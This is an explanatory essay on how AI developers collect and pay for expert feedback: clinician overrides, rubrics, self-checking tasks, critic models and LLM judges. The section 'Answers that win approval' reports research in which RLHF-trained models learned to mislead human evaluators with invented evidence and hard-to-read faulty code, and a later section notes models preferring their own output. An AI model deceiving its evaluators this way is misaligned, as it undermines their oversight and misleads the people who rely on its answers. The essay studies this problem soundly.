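Medicine and law have fewer steps that are plainly true or false. *FaithMed* (2026) instead scores each step of a medical answer on criteria suited to that step, such as how well the model searched for evidence or judged its quality. It then compares steps taken in similar situations. A physician could help write the criteria, but a model applies them during training, so the method is closer to using a rubric for each step than to collecting expert labels.

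### Records of work: when clinicians overrule a recommendation

Collecting the data described so far takes experts away from their jobs, but hospital software already records an expert judgment whenever a clinician rejects its advice. One review found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. In *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), Singh, Gupta and colleagues at the company Altitude propose treating each override as a preference for what the clinician did over what the system recommended.

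Overrides have some advantages over choices made for a dataset. The clinician knows the patient, faces the consequences of the decision, and may pick a treatment the system would never have suggested. The record can later include what happened to the patient, which no rubric or pairwise choice can supply.

Software doesn't record why a clinician overruled a recommendation, and there can be many reasons. She may disagree with it, know something that isn't in the patient's file, lack time, have to follow a clinic rule, or lack the skill to carry it out. As an example of the last, the paper describes a nurse practitioner who agrees that a heart failure drug is right for a patient but has never started anyone on it, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist.

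Singh and colleagues therefore give each clinician a skill level κ between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine. In patient state s and under payment contract c, the probability that the clinician prefers action a′ to the recommendation r is

P(a′ preferred to r) = σ(β(κ) · (R(s, a′, c) − R(s, r, c))), where β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

This is the Bradley-Terry model with two changes. The reward R depends on how the clinic is paid, and β makes skilled clinicians' choices follow the reward more closely. The training loss also gives more weight to clinicians with a higher β.

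Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians refer patients because they lack confidence with the drug, while 15 skilled ones prescribe it. If everyone counts equally, the system learns to stop recommending a good treatment, which the paper calls suppression bias. The correction gives each clinician a weight of β₀ + β₁ × skill. If the larger group has a skill of 0.2 and the smaller group 0.9, then with β₀ = 1 and β₁ = 5 the total weight is 35 × 2 = 70 for referral and 15 × 5.5 = 82.5 for the drug, so the system keeps recommending the drug. With β₁ = 0.5, the totals are 38.5 and about 22, and the system still learns to recommend referral. The correction therefore depends on the value of β₁, which the paper doesn't measure.

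Estimating the skill levels is a bigger problem. The method estimates each clinician's skill from how well the current reward model predicts their decisions, uses those estimates to update the reward model, and repeats. If it began with equal weights in this example, the first reward model would favor referral, and the 35 clinicians who refer would appear more skilled. The paper notes that the process can settle on a shared bias.

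Its safeguard is to compare the finished reward model with patients' outcomes and start again if the preferred actions are associated with worse outcomes. Outcomes are an external check and don't enter the training loss. They are hard to interpret, because clinicians may be more likely to refer sicker patients, who would do worse with or without a referral.

The paper reports no test of the proposal. According to the paper, the method grew out of the company's work with clinics, and validation is underway. It gives an illustrative estimate that 50 clinicians could produce 500,000 to 750,000 records in six months, which would require each to respond to around 100 recommendations per working day. At that rate, many clinicians would accept recommendations without much thought. Mistakes could also become permanent. If the system wrongly stops suggesting a treatment, clinicians can no longer accept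 or override that suggestion, so no new data would reveal the error.

I think overrides are still worth collecting if clinicians can give a reason with one click. That would distinguish disagreement from lack of time or skill far more reliably than inferring the reason afterward. A law firm could collect reasons the same way when a partner rejects a draft.

### Tasks that check themselves

An expert can build a problem and a way to check whether a model has solved it, instead of judging answers. For the supplier dispute, a lawyer could assemble the contract, the delivery records and a folder of emails, one of which extends the deadline by ten days. A program would then check the date in the letter and the amount of damages it claims. The policy can attempt the task thousands of times without taking more of the lawyer's time, and can learn from its own successes to do things she never demonstrated.

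The task must be neither too easy nor too hard, because the policy learns nothing from a GRPO group in which all 16 answers fail or all 16 succeed. Mehta and colleagues describe how experts at Surge AI test leading models on a task while writing it, and adjust it until the models sometimes succeed. Partial credit also helps, because an answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria then gets a higher reward than one that meets 15. If a task is still too hard, a few demonstrations may raise the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

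Experts can also include the obstacles that make real work difficult. In CoreCraft, a simulated business, a search for "Vortex Labs" finds nothing because the database lists the brand as "VortexLabs". Weaker models accept the empty result, while better ones try another spelling. But CoreCraft uses a model to judge most of the success criteria, so the gains from training on it don't show what fully automatic checks would achieve.

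Building such tasks is error-prone. If the lawyer leaves the email with the new deadline out of the folder, the model in training can pass only by guessing. Zeng and colleagues had one model attempt each task and report any missing or contradictory information, and another model repair the task. In one case, the repair added a supplier's missing freight charge of 15 cents per carton but still left the model in training to compare the costs itself. Careful planning and repair together added 81 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons. The researchers didn't compare their tasks with ones that professionals had built, so their results don't show whether experts would notice problems that the models missed.

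The greater weakness is that the program checks only the deadline and the damages. A policy might learn to state both correctly in a letter no client would send, so lawyers should read some of the answers that pass.

### Matching the data to the gap

No single kind of data fills every gap that experts' choices leave. Developers can fill some gaps by adding a question to the comparison, such as whether each answer is fit to use or what the improvement is worth. To fill others, they need experts to do a different kind of work. In the table, "new ability" means that the policy can learn from the data to produce answers it would rarely or never have written before.

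| Data | Absolute acceptability | Strength | Location of the fault | Reason | New ability | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices | No | No | No | No | Little | No |
| Rubrics | If some criteria are mandatory | Through the weights | Which criterion failed | Yes, if experts can state it | Little | No |
| Demonstrations | Yes, for one answer | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Edits | If the expert fixes everything | Roughly, from the amount changed | Yes | No | Some | No |
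| Written criticism | If the expert gives a verdict | In words | Yes, if it is specific | Yes | Little | No |
| Step-level labels | Yes, for correctness | No | Yes | No | Little | No |
| Clinicians' overrides | No | No | Which recommendation failed | Only if the clinician records it | Some | Yes, but the cause is uncertain |
| Tasks with automatic checks | Yes, for what the program checks | Through partial credit | Which check failed | No | Yes, if the model sometimes succeeds | Only in simulation |

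## The cost of expert judgment, and whether experts can judge models that match them

Pairwise choices, demonstrations, edits and criticism all take experts' time, and an industry now sells that time to AI developers. Firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI recruit professionals as contractors, organize the work and deliver the finished data. In Dzieza and Field's *Feeding the machine* (2025), investors and industry insiders roughly estimate that developers spent more than $10 billion on training data in 2025. About five companies accounted for the vast majority of that spending.

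Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Some work ten hours a week and others 40 or more. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) lists lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths among Mercor's trainers, and gives valuations of $10 billion for Mercor and $25 billion for Surge AI. Mercor has recently raised another $250 million, according to Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026).

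Experts' pay varies widely. The job board AITraining.jobs publishes advertised rates from dozens of platforms in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) and lists them by field in *The AI Training Rate Card*. Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* summarizes a Bloomberg report on the pay Mercor and Surge AI offer, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) covers lawyers' pay.

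| Work | Advertised hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All AI training jobs | Median $50, typically $35 to $150 | AITraining.jobs |
| Law, medicine and finance, open to US residents | From $24 (Volga Partners) to $300 (Surge AI) | AITraining.jobs |
| Medical secretaries, film directors and private detectives at Mercor | $20 to $185 | Slashdot |
| Civil rights attorneys | $400 | PYMNTS |
| Startup chief executives and venture capital partners at Surge AI | Up to $1,000 | Slashdot |

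The highest rates probably apply to very few hours of work. Mercor pays its professionals more than $1.5 million a day, according to Slashdot. Spread over 30,000 people, that is about $50 each per day, or $350 a week, which is seven hours' pay at the median rate or three and a half at $100 an hour. The payment total and the headcount may not cover exactly the same people, but the typical contractor seems to do this work on the side or spend a lot of time waiting for it.

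### From rating answers to writing criteria

The first chatbots learned mostly from contractors who rated their answers. Dzieza and Field call such preferences "a crude signal", because a model can learn to compliment the user more easily than it can learn to check its facts. They add that when experts judge the answers, the answers often just sound more expert. Developers now pay thousands of professionals to write rubrics instead, hoping that detailed criteria will improve models in law and consulting as automatic checks did in programming.

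The contractors' tasks reflect this change. Fortune reports that Mercor's contractors use detailed rubrics to grade a model's financial memos and legal briefs. Malone also mentions professionals who demonstrate how they approach a problem. On some projects, experts write rubrics only for requests that the model still fails, so they first have to find one. On others, they write an ideal answer to go with the rubric, or an account of every step that led to the answer. AI companies still want ordinary judgment as well. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes reporters whom these companies hired to decide whether a text is clear, accurate and well structured.

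Dzieza and Field found that writing a rubric often takes ten hours or more, and that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of them for a single training run. At $100 an hour, 100,000 ten-hour rubrics would cost $100 million. That is a lot to spend given that physicians' rubrics did no better than model-written ones in an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues.

The market's turn to rubrics isn't strong evidence that rubrics are better training data, because developers keep their results secret and may be copying one another. Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen, says developers still buy the older kinds of data too, and calls the old and new kinds "almost complementary", though he sells both. Vendors also told Dzieza and Field that law has so far been harder to verify than software, finance or consulting. If they are right, lawyers' choices may stay useful for longer than programmers'.

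### What a million dollars buys

Suppose a developer wants 10,000 comparisons of professional documents. If each takes an hour, as in GDPval, and experts earn $100 an hour, the bill is

10,000 × 1 hour × $100 = $1,000,000

before any repeat labels and before the vendor's own fee. Small changes to the plan make a big difference:

| Plan for 10,000 pairs | Pay to experts |
|---|---|
| One expert per pair, one hour, $100 an hour | $1,000,000 |
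| Three experts per pair | $3,000,000 |
| One expert at the $50 median rate | $500,000 |
| One attorney at $400 an hour | $4,000,000 |
| One expert at $100 an hour, at the pace of JudgmentBench's lawyers | $32,000 |

The last plan is less of a bargain than it looks, because those lawyers took about two minutes per pair, skimmed most of what they judged, and tended to favor the longer document. A developer who pays per comparison or sets a short time limit is likely to get this kind of judgment.

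With a fixed budget, the developer must also choose between labeling more pairs and labeling the same pairs several times. At GDPval's level of agreement, and if all pairs were equally hard, a million dollars would buy 10,000 single labels that are 82% accurate or 3,333 majority verdicts, from three labels each, that are 91% accurate. As a rough rule for close pairs, a label with accuracy p carries (2p − 1)² as much information as a perfect one. The single labels together carry as much information as about 4,100 perfect labels, and the majority verdicts as much as about 2,300. For training, it is therefore better to label new pairs. Repeat labels are more useful in the test set, where the developer needs to know which answer is better.

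The same 10,000 hours would produce about 1,400 demonstrations at seven hours each, or 1,000 rubrics at ten. Each comparison costs less than either, but comparisons lose value fastest as the policy changes. Buying more of them also brings diminishing returns. If the trend Stiennon and colleagues found for Reddit summaries held for professional documents, a second million would raise the reward model's accuracy by about one percentage point.

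### Cancelled projects, unknown clients and borrowed judgment

Paying experts at expert rates doesn't guarantee their full attention. Ruth Fowler, a television writer who turned to AI training when her usual work dried up, writes in a Longreads essay (2026) that she was "hired and fired on seven different projects over four different platforms" between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes similar insecurity even among people earning $150 an hour. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports accusations of underpayment and wage theft in the wider industry.

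Some of the interruptions happen because developers buy data in batches. They train on one batch and see what improved before ordering more. Meanwhile the experts wait, and some take other work. Preference data makes this worse because developers need new comparisons after each round of training. If different people label each batch, a change in the labels may come from the new experts rather than the new model.

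The million dollars in the example could instead pay 20 lawyers to work ten hours a week for 50 weeks. This would give the developer a stable panel whose members could judge some pairs twice, explain unusual choices and learn what the project needs. A developer who needs many specialties for short periods would find such a panel harder to arrange.

Secrecy is another problem. Josh Dzieza spoke with dozens of workers for a feature in The Verge, which Longreads summarizes. They usually know the developer only as "the client", and confidentiality agreements stop them from describing their projects even to colleagues. But an expert can't judge a letter well without knowing who will read it. Physicians in the HealthBench data disagreed about twice as often when a prompt lacked context or was ambiguous. A developer can tell experts what kind of user the model is for without revealing its own name.

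Experts may also hand the judgment to a chatbot. Data firms forbid this, and some monitor workers' screens to prevent it, but they give workers reasons to do it. One retail specialist had to write requests that a model would fail. Her time limit per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She began turning off the monitoring software and asking ChatGPT and Copilot for ideas, then used another chatbot to make the result sound more human.

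If experts copied a chatbot's verdicts, it would be hard to notice in a pairwise dataset, because copying can make the labels look more reliable. JudgmentBench's lawyers agreed with each other about 55% of the time. Suppose a third of them had copied one chatbot, which agreed with the other lawyers at that same rate. Two labels for the same pair would then both come from the chatbot one time in nine. Those labels would always match, which would raise overall agreement to about 60%. A developer who kept only the raters with the highest agreement might keep the ones who copied.

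A better check is to plant pairs with an error that specialists recognize and common chatbots miss, such as relying on a real case that a court has since overruled. These pairs will need replacing as chatbots improve. Giving experts enough time and steady work would also reduce the temptation to let a chatbot do the judging.

### When experts can't improve the answer

Some experts struggle to find questions that a model can't answer. A worker with a master's degree in linguistics had spent a year writing rubrics for such questions. By late 2025 he could finish one a week at best, down from three or four, because the model kept finding the right papers, even on obscure theories and languages. His project ended soon afterward.

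Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested physicians more systematically in the paper that introduced HealthBench. The physicians wrote the best answers they could to health questions, some working unaided and others starting from models' answers. Those who worked unaided scored below the models. Physicians who started from the answers of models from around September 2024 improved on them, but those who started from the answers of April 2025 models did not on average.

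The test understates what physicians know. It scored answers against long lists of criteria, which favors thorough writing, and physicians don't normally write chatbot replies. The average score also hides how edits changed individual answers, so one physician may have removed a dangerous error while another deleted useful detail. Still, adding a missing warning should raise an answer's score, so if physicians had regularly found serious faults in the newer answers, their edits would probably have raised the average. The models that wrote those answers are also more than a year and a half old, and current ones are stronger.

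An expert who can't write a better answer than either of two may still be able to tell which one is better. A physician, for example, may see that one recommends the wrong dose. This is a good reason to keep asking experts for choices after their demonstrations and edits stop helping. But choosing also gets harder as models improve, because the answers contain fewer errors and the remaining ones are harder to find.

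This also raises the price of a reliable label. In the earlier example, a majority verdict that is 91% accurate takes three experts and costs $300. If each expert is right only 60% of the time, the same accuracy takes more than 40 experts and costs over $4,000 per pair. Adding experts doesn't help if they all miss the same error.

### Answers that win approval

Training can make errors harder to find, because a policy earns reward for any answer the judge approves of, correct or not. Wen, Zhong and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave human evaluators three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was right.

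After RLHF, the evaluators approved more of the models' answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Although nobody had trained the models to deceive, they had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

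The models were small by current standards, and the time limit was strict. A lawyer with an hour would catch more, but her time is limited too. If one of a memo's 40 citations is invented and she has time to check ten at random, she will miss it three times out of four. If she checks only the citations in the first section, as a hurried reader might, training could move the errors to later sections without any planning by the policy.

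Trained professionals can still be misled by a confident wrong answer. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. The group that received the model's normal advice scored 85%, while the group that received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73%. If the whole difference came from those three cases, the second group scored about 23 points lower on them.

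The physicians were making diagnoses rather than comparing answers, and seeing a second, conflicting answer might have made them suspicious. The researchers also planted the errors, whereas RLHF would select for errors that judges tend to miss. So the trial shows that experts can follow bad advice, but not how often they would pick the worse of two answers.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems persuaded people more reliably than championship debaters and professional canvassers, even when the human experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. These experiments measured persuasion, so it is easy to read too much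 into them about whether experts can judge models that match them.

The experts in these experiments were persuading people, not judging answers, so the results don't show that a debater, let alone a physician, would approve a wrong answer. Changing someone's mind about a political issue or a donation is also different from hiding a mistake in a contract.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's advantage to the amount of information it can supply quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. A reader who can't check every claim may be swayed by the number of claims, which would also fit the lawyers' preference for longer memos. Developers could therefore limit the length of both answers in a comparison and give experts time in proportion to the number of claims to check.

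### Giving the expert help

A model can help by criticizing the answers before the expert chooses. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI found that people who saw a model's criticism of a summary noticed about 50% more flaws. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues then trained a model to criticize code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). It found more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, and for naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticism to human criticism 63% of the time.

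The critic also invented bugs. People working with it found about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer invented ones, so human judgment still helped. Code suits this arrangement because a reviewer can run the program to check whether a reported bug is real. A lawyer can look up a case that a critic says doesn't exist, but she can't check in the same way whether a letter is too aggressive.

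Criticism can also mislead, as the wrong advice in the trial with physicians did. To guard against this, the expert could choose first, then read the criticism and revise her choice if she wants to. The developer could keep both choices and measure how often criticism changes a verdict, and whether planted false criticism changes it as often as true criticism. A critic from a different developer would also be less likely to share the policy's blind spots. Reading criticism of both answers takes time, but it may save more if it directs the lawyer to the doubtful citation.

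Another approach is to split the work into parts that people can check. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, by Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021), is an early example. A model summarized short sections of a book, then summarized those summaries until one remained. People could judge each step without reading the whole book. The final summaries were sensible but matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of the books. Each step may look fine even when the final summary fails to convey the overall story.

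The same could happen with a contract in which two clauses are each acceptable alone but contradict each other, so somebody still needs to read the whole document. Narrow questions don't guarantee agreement either, since physicians who checked single HealthBench criteria didn't always agree.

Splitting the work lets a developer pay for the right kind of expertise. Checking 40 citations at three minutes each takes two hours, which costs $100 at the market's median rate and $800 at a top attorney's. A paralegal could check them, and the attorney could spend her hour on whether the argument would persuade a judge. If the paralegal finds an invented case, the attorney doesn't need to read that memo. The winning memo in the dataset will also have passed a full check, which one hurried reader couldn't provide.

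### Training a model to judge in the expert's place

A developer can also collect a limited number of expert labels and train an LLM judge to imitate them. The judge can then label as many pairs as the developer wants at very low cost. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts nearly as often as experts agreed with each other, with a gap of less than five percentage points. DeepSeek's proof verifier learned from mathematicians' scores well enough to guide training without new scores from them.

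Models given only the experts' instructions perform less consistently. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on five labeling tasks in finance, law and biomedicine, with 200 items per task. It gave the models the official guidelines for each task and compared their answers with labels that human experts had agreed on. The table shows results for four of the models, answering without special techniques.

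| Task | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (REFinD) | 64.0% | 63.5% | 67.5% | 59.0% |
| Finance (FOMC) | 63.0% | 66.5% | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| Law (CUAD) | 83.5% | 84.0% | 84.5% | 86.5% |
| Law (FoDS) | 47.0% | 43.0% | 44.5% | 47.0% |
| Biomedicine (CODA-19) | 63.5% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 79.5% |
| Average | 64.2% | 65.3% | 67.8% | 68.7% |

Every model's scores on the two legal tasks differ by about 40 points, so a developer should test a judge separately on each kind of legal work. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered every average slightly, and the two models built for extended reasoning were rarely significantly better.

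Tseng and colleagues also had groups of three models discuss their labels. Accuracy improved and the models ended in almost complete agreement, but they still made errors, sometimes when one of them had started with the right label. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement among several LLM judges is therefore weak evidence that their verdict is correct.

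These models are now old, and the tasks used fixed categories instead of pairs. Newer models are much better judges in some respects. Claude Opus 4.8 easily outperformed the lawyers in JudgmentBench, though another Claude model had written the documents.

That last detail calls for caution, because models can favor their own work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In the October 2026 round, reported in Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

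Epoch is one small organization, and its staff decided which work was better, so the result may not carry over to law or medicine. A model that rates its own work highly might still judge other models' work fairly. But during training, the judge often comes from the same model family as the policy. If both favor the same kinds of answers, the judge will reward those answers and underrate a better one by a lawyer, so the policy will learn little from the lawyer's answer.

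Hong's results also show that experts can still judge today's best models on some professional work. Epoch's staff found that the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. An experienced colleague notices these faults, but a model with the same habits may not. Experts' judgment is probably most useful on long, open-ended tasks like these, and least useful on self-contained questions like those the linguist could no longer make difficult.

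A developer can therefore split the labeling between experts and an LLM judge. Suppose the judge labels 7,000 of the 10,000 pairs in the earlier example with high confidence. Experts label the other 3,000 for $300,000 and a random 500 of the judge's pairs for $50,000, so the total is $350,000 instead of $1 million. If the experts' labels match the judge's on about 80% of those 500, the margin of error on that agreement rate is about 3.5 percentage points.

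The random sample is essential because a judge can be confident and wrong. It should include pairs in which a human expert wrote one of the answers, since pairs of model answers can't reveal a preference for machine-written text. The experts who check the sample shouldn't see the judge's verdicts first. When an expert disagrees with the judge, a second expert should review the pair before the developer accepts either verdict, because the judge may have found an error that the first expert missed.
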